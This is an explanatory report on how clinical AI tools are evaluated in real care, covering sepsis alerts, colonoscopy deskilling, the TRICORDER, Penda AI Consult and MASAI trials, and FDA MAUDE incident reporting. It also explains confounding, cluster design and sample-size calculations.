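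*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that the University of California San Diego built and installed in its two emergency departments in December 2022. The model gives no score if a patient's data look unlike anything in the training data. Otherwise, if the patient is at risk, an alert listing the main reasons appears when a nurse opens the chart. The nurse can respond that infection is unlikely, that treatment is under way, or that they will tell a doctor immediately. There were only about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, and nurses left 5.9% unanswered.

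The researchers compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 in the 145 days after it. They reported that the alert was associated with a fall in the death rate of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), equivalent to 22 fewer deaths in five months. The share of patients who got the full set of recommended treatments was five percentage points higher than expected.

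The 1.9 points are the difference between the actual death rate after the launch, 9.5%, and the 11.4% predicted without the alert. The researchers made this prediction by fitting a statistical model to the monthly death rates before the launch, taking account of season, patient numbers, age, severity and Covid-19. The actual death rate fell by 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, which could easily be chance. More than half of the estimated benefit is therefore a predicted rise in deaths that did not occur. The prediction is reasonable, since the later period covered a winter, but the result depends on it. The fall was significant at one of the two hospitals and not at the other.

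In the published counts, 7.2 patients with sepsis arrived a day before the launch and 7.9 a day after it, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. So the death rate fell because there were more patients with sepsis, not because fewer of them died. Perhaps winter brought more sepsis and the alert kept deaths from rising with it. Or perhaps the alert added milder cases to the count by prompting more cultures and antibiotics, on which the Sepsis-3 definition depends. Patients in the two periods were about equally ill when their sepsis began, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Boussina and colleagues note that they had no comparison group from the same months and did not study patients who got antibiotics they didn't need.

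*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention in Emergency Care*, a 2025 systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts measured what happened in practice. These were a randomised trial and the studies of COMPOSER and of TREWS, the Johns Hopkins alert.

### Quick answers and slow answers

In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues published outcomes for TREWS, which had monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert went unconfirmed for longer, rather than comparing periods with and without the alert. After adjustment for severity and other differences, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with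 earlier confirmation (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%, according to the 2026 review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*.

Mirugwe describes this as a trial that showed reduced mortality. But every patient in the comparison had the alert, and nobody assigned patients to have theirs answered quickly or slowly. One reason for caution, given in Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, is that alerts may have gone unanswered longer where the care team was small or overwhelmed, and such a team might lose more patients with or without an alert.

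Some invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose the alert does nothing. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 600 arrive on quiet shifts, where 12% die and staff answer 80% of alerts quickly. The other 400 arrive on busy shifts, where 20% die and staff answer 40% of alerts quickly.

| | Quick answer | Slow answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on quiet shifts | 480 | 120 |
| Patients on busy shifts | 160 | 240 |
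| Expected deaths | 90 | 62 |
| Death rate | 14.0% | 17.3% |

Patients whose alerts were answered quickly do 3.3 points better in this example, even though the alert helped nobody. The difference between shifts is probably larger here than in most hospitals, and Adams and colleagues adjusted for many of the differences they could measure. The example shows only that an unmeasured difference in staffing could produce a gap of this size.

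Patients' symptoms can also bias the comparison. To confirm an alert, a clinician must agree that the patient may have sepsis, and Henry and colleagues found that clinicians more often dismissed true alerts when key symptoms were missing. The group without quick confirmation therefore contains more patients whose sepsis was hard to recognise, and doctors might have treated those patients late under any system. The bias runs the other way if staff respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, because quick responses will then seem less useful than they are.

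The COMPOSER study shows the same difficulty on a small scale. In the researchers' model, an 80-year-old man with moderate other illness would get antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse promised to tell a doctor, and after 14.5 hours if the nurse saw no sign of infection. Boussina and colleagues suggest faster treatment as a plausible way for the alert to save lives. But one would expect a patient who looks infected to get antibiotics sooner than one who does not, even without the alert.

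The TREWS study supports an association between prompt recognition and better survival among flagged patients. To determine whether the alert causes more of these patients to get prompt recognition, researchers also need patients who were not exposed to the alert.

### Doctors without their AI

Researchers can also use before-and-after comparisons to look for harm to the operators' own abilities. In August 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark polyps during colonoscopies. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the AI, so the same 19 doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

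The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its installation. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
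| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI may become less attentive without it. The figures have other possible explanations. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived and 1,382 in the three months after, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried in the later period. That period also fell in a winter wave of Covid-19, which could have changed who came for an examination. The study did not randomise when the AI was introduced and had no centres without AI for comparison. Detection with the AI was also lower than before it arrived, which is odd if the software helps and nothing else changed. However, doctors who search less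 carefully could miss more both with and without the AI.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, "loss of skill" may be the wrong name for it. Three months is a short time for someone to forget how to recognise an adenoma after thousands of examinations, but it is long enough to pick up a habit of waiting for the AI's mark to appear, or of treating the days without AI as less important. A reminder might correct a habit, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Sebin and Karaman Sebin wrote in September 2026 that deskilling in healthcare remains poorly quantified.

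Researchers could separate these explanations without much new technology. They could show the doctors recorded examinations before and after months of AI use, which would keep the patients and the workload constant and test recognition alone. They could also switch the software off for a while and see whether, and how quickly, unaided detection recovers.

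## Randomised trials in working clinics

A randomised trial assigns people at random to work with or without the AI, so a bad winter or a new protocol should affect both groups about equally. This addresses the main weakness of before-and-after comparisons, but such trials are still scarce. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models. Only 1,048 used real patients' data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

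### Why trials randomise clinicians or practices

In a drug trial, researchers usually randomise patients, but decision support also changes how the clinician works. If an AI has reminded a doctor 50 times to record a child's breathing rate, the doctor will probably record it for the next child even with the AI switched off. If that child is in the comparison group, the trial will understate the AI's effect.

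A language-model tool called AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gives an idea of how large this learning effect can be. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced its most serious warning. Among clinicians who could see the warnings, that share fell from 45% to 35% in 11 weeks. It stayed at 45–50% among colleagues who could not see them.

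Researchers therefore often run cluster trials, which randomise clinicians, or whole practices, together with all their patients. Clinicians who share a building can still learn from each other, and one told Korom and colleagues that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Randomising whole clinics would have prevented most of this, but Penda had only 16, so one unusually good clinic could have swayed the result.

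Cluster trials need more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Researchers allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ measures how alike the results of one clinician's patients are, from 0 (no more alike than other patients' results) to 1 (identical). For a later trial at Penda, the researchers planned on 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of only about 0.006. Even so, 9,000 patients would provide as much information as 6,000 randomised individually.

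### An AI stethoscope in 96 practices

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 general practices in the UK. Staff at 96 of them received AI stethoscopes and training, and the other 109 carried on as usual. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then check the recording for signs of a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, or a diseased valve. The trial's published protocol let clinicians decide when to use the device.

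The main result comes from an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares groups as they were randomised, whether or not people used the tool they were given. The trial therefore compared everyone registered at the 96 practices with everyone registered at the other 109. After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the stethoscope group was 0.94 times the rate in the other group (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02), so there was no clear difference. Medicine Today's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports no significant increase for atrial fibrillation or valve disease either.

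Clinicians examined at most about 1.8% of patients with the device. The 96 practices had 701,933 registered patients and recorded 12,725 examinations with it. The 972 clinicians who used it averaged 13 examinations each, about one a month. Even a large benefit to so few people could be too small to detect in an average over all the patients.

Newspapers reported a success months before the full paper appeared. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the trial had already finished by then and that the early results differed from the paper's only in the analysis. At a conference in August 2025, the researchers had presented a per-protocol analysis, which compares people according to the care they actually received. They could link the records of about half of the patients examined with the stethoscope, and they compared these patients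 with similar ones at the control practices. The examined patients had 2.33 times the rate of heart failure diagnoses (95% interval 1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times the rate for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times the rate for valve disease.

These ratios are not randomised evidence, because the trial randomised practices and clinicians then decided which patients to examine. They were more likely to use a heart monitor when a patient was breathless or had swollen ankles, and such patients would get more heart diagnoses even with an ordinary stethoscope. A commenter on StatsChat quotes the paper as reporting that the examined patients were older and had higher rates of high blood pressure and kidney disease. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, but a doctor's suspicion during a consultation may never be recorded.

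The main result offers a rough check on the association. Suppose that the stethoscope really multiplies diagnoses by 2.33 among the 1.8% of patients examined, and that those patients would otherwise have *r* times the average rate of diagnosis. The ratio for the whole group should then be

1 + 0.018 × *r* × (2.33 − 1)

If the examined patients had average risk (*r* = 1), the ratio would be 1.02, at the top of the trial's interval. If they had three times the average risk, which seems more realistic for people having their hearts examined, it would be 1.07, well above the interval. A doubling of diagnoses is therefore hard to reconcile with the randomised result. A smaller benefit, near 1.28, the bottom of the per-protocol interval, would still be consistent with that result.

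Medcalf's article for Imperial College London, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, attributes the main result primarily to inconsistent use. In it, Kelshiker says that use declined in some practices because the device added steps to routine care and did not work well with the electronic records. But the intention-to-treat analysis includes low use in the estimated effect rather than correcting for it. A health service that buys these stethoscopes and trains its staff in the same way should expect some staff to stop using them too.

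*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes an earlier trial with a similar aim, which randomised 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to have an AI look for weakly pumping hearts in electrocardiograms or to give usual care. The teams with AI diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% for the others. One likely reason this trial had more success than TRICORDER is that clinics already record electrocardiograms, so nobody had to remember to use a new instrument.

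### What trial reports should include about users

Readers can recognise dilution only if researchers report how much people used the tool. Two international guidelines cover this kind of information. CONSORT-AI (2020) extends the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers who follow it report the AI's version, its intended users, the expertise those users need to handle the input data, how the AI fitted into the trial setting, and how its output contributed to decisions. They also report an analysis of the AI's errors.

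DECIDE-AI (2022) is a reporting guideline for small, early studies in live care, and it calls for more detail about the people using the AI. Researchers should report how they recruited and trained users, when in the workflow users saw the output, and who made the final decision. They should report how often people used the system, whether people used it as intended, how often users agreed with it, and why users did not follow its advice when they disagreed. The guideline also covers usability, learning curves and any changes the AI caused in the workflow.

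Both are guidelines for reporting, so a badly designed trial can comply with them. They still help a hospital judge whether a result would apply to its own staff. Many of the DECIDE-AI items would also be worth including in reports of large trials. If TRICORDER had not reported the 12,725 examinations, for example, a reader could easily have concluded that the algorithms had failed.

### AI Consult, with a button and without

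Penda's clinics rely on clinical officers, who train for three years and then diagnose and prescribe independently. In February 2024, Penda gave them a first version of AI Consult. An officer who wanted advice clicked a button, and GPT-4o commented on the notes.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied this version between July and September 2024. They reported the 115 harmful recommendations in 1,469 encounters (7.8%) that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite. Reviewers considered 37 of them major safety concerns and 78 minor, and follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of encounters. In 362 encounters they kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the AI.

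Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. This may be because clinicians could often "follow" harmful advice without changing anything, whereas good advice usually required a change. When the researchers audited the major concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes.

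In the second version, from January 2025, the button disappeared. The software now checks the notes whenever the clinician finishes a section, and shows one of three signals:

- Green is a tick, meaning no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell for moderate concerns, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up for serious concerns, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can then leave the plan as it is, even after a red alert. Several details of the design came from testing. Penda first considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. An early design had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. After the launch, staff who shadowed clinicians at work found that heavy use had slowed the responses,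 which had not happened in testing. Penda's engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues evaluated this version in 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda had randomly assigned half the clinicians in each clinic to have AI Consult. It ran unseen for the other half, so the researchers could compare the alerts in both groups. Physicians used the clinical notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which group each visit came from. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

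The improvement came mostly after Penda started what it called active deployment. In the first month, clinicians received training but little encouragement. About 35–40% of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert, nearly the same as among clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues at each clinic as coaches, discussed real cases where an alert had helped, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers on unresolved red alerts. The share dropped to 20%, while it stayed at 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts.

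The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month (95% interval −3.0% to 11.1%) and 12.7% afterwards (6.8% to 18.3%). Coaching probably helped, but the intervals overlap, and Penda also fixed the slow responses and adjusted the alerts in the same period. The reduction in test-ordering errors, by contrast, was slightly smaller in the later period. A hospital that installs similar software without the coaching should not count on a 13% reduction in treatment errors.

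There are also reasons to doubt the size of the reductions. The published figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and diagnostic errors in about 35%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* suggests that these unusually high rates and a non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the result. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. AI Consult also led clinicians to write longer notes, which may get better ratings for the same care.

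In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. OpenAI funded the study, and its employees took part in the analysis.

### The 2026 trial

Four days after that evaluation ended, a larger test of patient outcomes began in Penda's 16 clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned them after three and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit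 with unresolved symptoms, a need for unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. An expert panel, also unaware of the groups, decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Oddly, the two results point in opposite directions, though neither establishes a difference.

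The most likely explanation is that the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across clinics. This happened by chance, as the trial randomised clinicians across the whole network. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients were in the AI group and 24 in the comparison group. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, because patients there are sicker or have less money for medicines, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics rather than the effect of AI. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

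| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 15 of 2,000 (0.75%) |
| Clinic B | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) | 75 of 2,000 (3.75%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 90 of 4,000 (2.25%) |

The AI prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with it because more of the patients in the AI group attend clinic B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues' model compares patients within clinics and allows for differences between clinicians. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, which fits this explanation. The 2025 evaluation had largely avoided the problem by splitting the clinicians evenly within each clinic.

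TRICORDER has a similar gap between its raw counts and its published result. Medcalf gives counts of 1,342 and 1,984 new heart failure cases, which work out to an 18% lower rate per registered patient in the stethoscope group, but the published ratio puts the rate only 6% lower. The analysis presumably adjusted for differences between the practices.

Two features of the Kenyan trial could have made any benefit look smaller than it was. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, so clinicians had no extra encouragement like that given in 2025. The comparison group had probably already learned from AI Consult, since clinicians had used the first version in nearly half of all consultations in the summer of 2024.

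### Good alerts, half followed

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It rated the AI's output as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (92%), and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

That last figure includes cases where clinicians followed part of the advice. They followed it fully in 195 cases and rejected it in 232, so even if the panel had objected to all 427 of those decisions, at least 289 of the 716 unjustified ones must have involved partly followed advice. Accept-or-reject measures miss such cases, as Sivaraman and colleagues objected. Under-reliance seems to have been the main problem here, unlike with the sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins, where most dismissals were right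 by the later criteria.

But the panel had only the records, which might not show that a clinician skipped a test because the patient could not pay for it. Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being worth a busy clinician's time. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and says they are seldom wrong, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a reprint of an article by the US radio network NPR.

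In a separate review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 70% higher with AI Consult. But the trial found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition. AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient and appeared to save 15 cents on antibiotics.

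### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That would be a remarkable achievement for software that comments on notes. For two equal groups with failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the total number of patients needed is roughly

2 × 1.5 × 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.5 is the design effect, and 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

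| True reduction in failures | Failure rate with AI | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | about 7,000 |
| 25% | 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| 20% | 1.6% | about 52,000 |
| 10% | 1.8% | about 220,000 |

A trial needs at least four times as many patients to detect an effect half the size. If AI Consult prevents 23% of failures, as the adjusted estimate suggests, a trial would need about 39,000 patients to have a good chance of showing it, four times as many as this one enrolled. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Enrolling that many at this trial's rate would take more than three years.

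Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing outcomes, but there were only 31 among the patients analysed. The reviewers did not attribute any serious event to the AI. With 4,693 patients in the AI group, the true rate of serious events caused by the AI could still be as high as about one in 1,600, by the same calculation as for a usability test without errors. Penda has 400,000 visits a year, so the trial could not rule out about 250 such events a year.

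In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says that many conditions in primary care get better on their own, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes. Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. AI Consult flagged his heart rate, she listened to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She said he would have gone home without the alert. If he had, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later, and a trial like this one would have counted his visit as a success.

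### When the reviewer has seen the patient

If outcomes are too rare to measure, researchers have to rely on experts' opinions of the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how much those opinions depend on whether the expert has met the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, then rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

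Unlike a cluster trial, this study randomised only the order in which the physician read two plans for each patient, one made with AI and one without. An error in the records system spoiled that order at first, so the ratings cover about 450 of the 660 patients. The design needs far fewer patients than a comparison of outcomes because it compares two plans for the same patient. But the AI never affected anyone's treatment, so the study could not measure its effect on health. The health workers may also have written better first plans as they learned from earlier comments, which would make the AI look less useful.

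The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and that share was only 0.9 percentage points lower among the revised plans, a difference well within what chance could produce. The revised plans left out a needed medicine less often but included more useless tests. The AI led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and only one of each came back positive.

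Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 of the patients found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. The physicians who had met those same patients saw a drop of only 3.6 points, which could be chance. The researchers had picked these 59 partly because the physicians' ratings were extreme, so these patients are not typical. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right, particularly about the long-term benefits of treating high blood pressure, but the physicians knew things about the patients that were not in the notes.

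All the ratings of care quality at Penda came from people reading notes. The Nigerian result is a reason to discount those ratings somewhat, especially as AI Consult was designed to improve notes. The result also suggests that health workers are only slightly good at picking out the AI's better suggestions. In Nigeria they followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all the suggestions.

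### A reading procedure built around the AI

The Swedish MASAI trial tested using AI scores to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's breast screening programme. In the trial's AI group, software called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also supported the radiologists' decisions as they read.

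*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the results for 105,915 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, a ratio of 1.29 (95% interval 1.09 to 1.51), with no significant increase in false alarms. Their reading workload fell by 44%. If the whole reduction came from having one radiologist read an examination instead of two, only about one examination in nine still had two readers.

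Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports the final results. Interval cancers were 12% less frequent in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether the new procedure was meaningfully worse, and the result is reassuring on that question. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

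MASAI randomised individual women, which is easier when the AI's main effect is to decide how many people read an image. It also had little of TRICORDER's dilution, because every examination in the AI group went through the software whether or not a radiologist chose to use it. Managers could build the AI into the procedure because screening is uniform work, with one type of image and one question, whereas a clinical officer at Penda sees everything from malaria to heart defects.

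The trial tested the software and the new procedure together, so it does not show what either would do alone. A hospital that bought the software but kept two readers for every image would not get the same saving. A hospital that dropped the second reader but used different software would be taking a risk that the trial did not measure.

### Models that change faster than trials

The usual objection to trials of AI is that the model is out of date before the results appear. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their last patient in July 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month, and the paper came out in June 2026. The researchers call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to reason better. A trial of 139,000 patients would take longer, and several more models would be released before it ended.

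How much this matters depends on what limited the result. The panel approved of 92% of AI Consult's red alerts, so a perfect model could improve at most the other 8%. But clinicians fully followed fewer than one alert in five. They might follow a newer model's alerts more often, or it might raise fewer alerts that are correct but unhelpful. It would still depend on what the clinician typed. When Abaluck and colleagues gave their model the physicians' observations instead of the health workers', its suggestions improved only slightly. A better algorithm in the AI stethoscope would not have helped the 98% of patients who were never examined with it.

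MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, which the comparison of versions tested against the newer 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The share of interval cancers given the highest score was practically unchanged, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The new version would probably do at least as well in the Swedish procedure, but there is little sign that it would catch more of the cancers that radiologists miss.

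The objection is strongest when a new model is used for a different job. A trial of software that comments on a clinician's notes gives little evidence about software that interviews the patient and drafts the plan, so researchers would have to test the latter separately.

They can also make trials faster. While the MASAI trial continued, its researchers published an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. TRICORDER took its diagnoses from existing health records, which avoided millions of follow-up calls. A clinic network that plans to replace its model anyway could give the new version to a random half of its clinicians first, as Penda did when it introduced the second version of AI Consult. The trial would then compare the new model with the old one, which is the choice the network faces.

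## Incident reports and recalls

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult could not rule out a serious harm affecting one patient in 2,000. Incident reports can reveal harms that rare, because they can come from every place where people use a product. Investigators work backwards from an injury to what the operator saw and did, but they can do this only if someone files a report with enough detail.

### How a report reaches the FDA

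In the US, reports about medical devices go into the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE), which the FDA runs and anyone can search. The law requires companies and hospitals to report some events, while clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* and *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describe the duties.

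| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer |
| Hospital or other user facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | No duty |

Suppose a nurse misreads the score from the hypothetical sepsis alert and the patient suffers organ failure. If staff connect the injury with the software, the hospital must tell the manufacturer. The manufacturer generally has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk to public health. The manufacturer adds its own account of the cause and chooses the codes that classify the problem, so the FDA usually receives the manufacturer's version of events. If the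 nurse notices the mistake in time to prevent the injury, the hospital does not have to report it.

The rules list user error as a possible cause of a reportable event, so a manufacturer cannot leave an injury unreported just because the operator made a mistake. But the reporting duties cover only devices, so they don't apply to exempt decision support.

Manufacturers do not always comply with reporting requirements. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes a study of reports on all kinds of devices from September 2019 to December 2022, which found that more than a million were late or had missing or invalid dates. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes another study, which found that the FDA had let some companies send incomplete, inaccurate or late information.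 The researchers estimated that this left at least 12,000 adverse events uncounted.

According to Boldrick and Fitzgerald's *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring* (2026), the FDA planned to move device reports into a combined system called AEMS by the end of May 2026. In July, The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used the old name, MAUDE. A new system may be easier to search, but the reports in it will still lack any details that reporters left out.

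### What the reports leave out

The FDA warns against using these reports to calculate how often events happen or to compare devices. MAUDE does not record how many times people used a device without incident, so ten reports could come from a thousand uses or a million. A report also does not establish that the device caused the event, because the reporter only has to suspect that it did. Many events go unreported. Staff may not connect the harm with a device or may not know how to report it, according to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*.

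It is often unclear whether AI played any part in a reported incident. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others might concern broken hardware, or a bad prediction that the reporter did not recognise as one. MAUDE has fields for a device's lot number and expiry date, but none specifically for what the software displayed or whether it uses AI.

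Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor for consumers, accounted for 594 of the reports. Every report omitted the place of the event, 32% omitted the date and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. For medical devices in general, 22% of reports omitted the date and 13% omitted the occupation.

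The codes can also mislead. Two of the 943 reports, both about the glucose monitor, were coded as deaths, but neither account linked the death to the device. In another case, an analysis of a patient's heart scan gave a false negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the error to an analyst rather than the software, but the report was coded only as an injury.

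Some failures never produce a reportable event. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that predicts an 80% chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 have it. No single wrong prediction is a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of the disease may not have it. Only someone who looks at all 100 patients can tell that the predictions are far too high. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it, and nobody has a reason to report that. Babic and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on major changes to the training data or to the conditions of use.

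### Use problems and harm

In 2023, David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia published an analysis of 266 MAUDE reports from January 2015 to October 2021. The researchers had confirmed that the 25 devices in these reports used machine learning. They sorted the events by whether the main problem was with the device or with how someone used it.

| Type of problem | Events | Events in which a patient came to harm |
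|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |
| Use | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |

Use problems were rare in the reports, but they were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95% interval 2.5 to 7.0).

The researchers attributed 82% of events to problems with the data going into the device and about 9% to errors in the algorithm. In 203 of the 218 events with input problems, the device failed to capture any data, mostly because of mechanical faults such as broken parts or a scanner arm that moved unexpectedly. The device captured data containing errors in only 15.

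One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports (69%). If its reports are excluded, the 25 algorithm errors could make up as much as 30% of the rest. The small share of algorithm errors in the full set therefore reflects that machine's hardware more than the reliability of medical AI.

The mammography machine does not explain the difference in harm, though. From the published descriptions, it seems to have been involved in only one of the ten harmful use problems, in which someone entered data incorrectly and biopsy markers ended up in the wrong place. If that was its only use problem, then among the reports about other devices, patients were harmed in 9 of 17 use problems and 8 of 65 device problems, so the rate of harm was still about four times higher for use problems.

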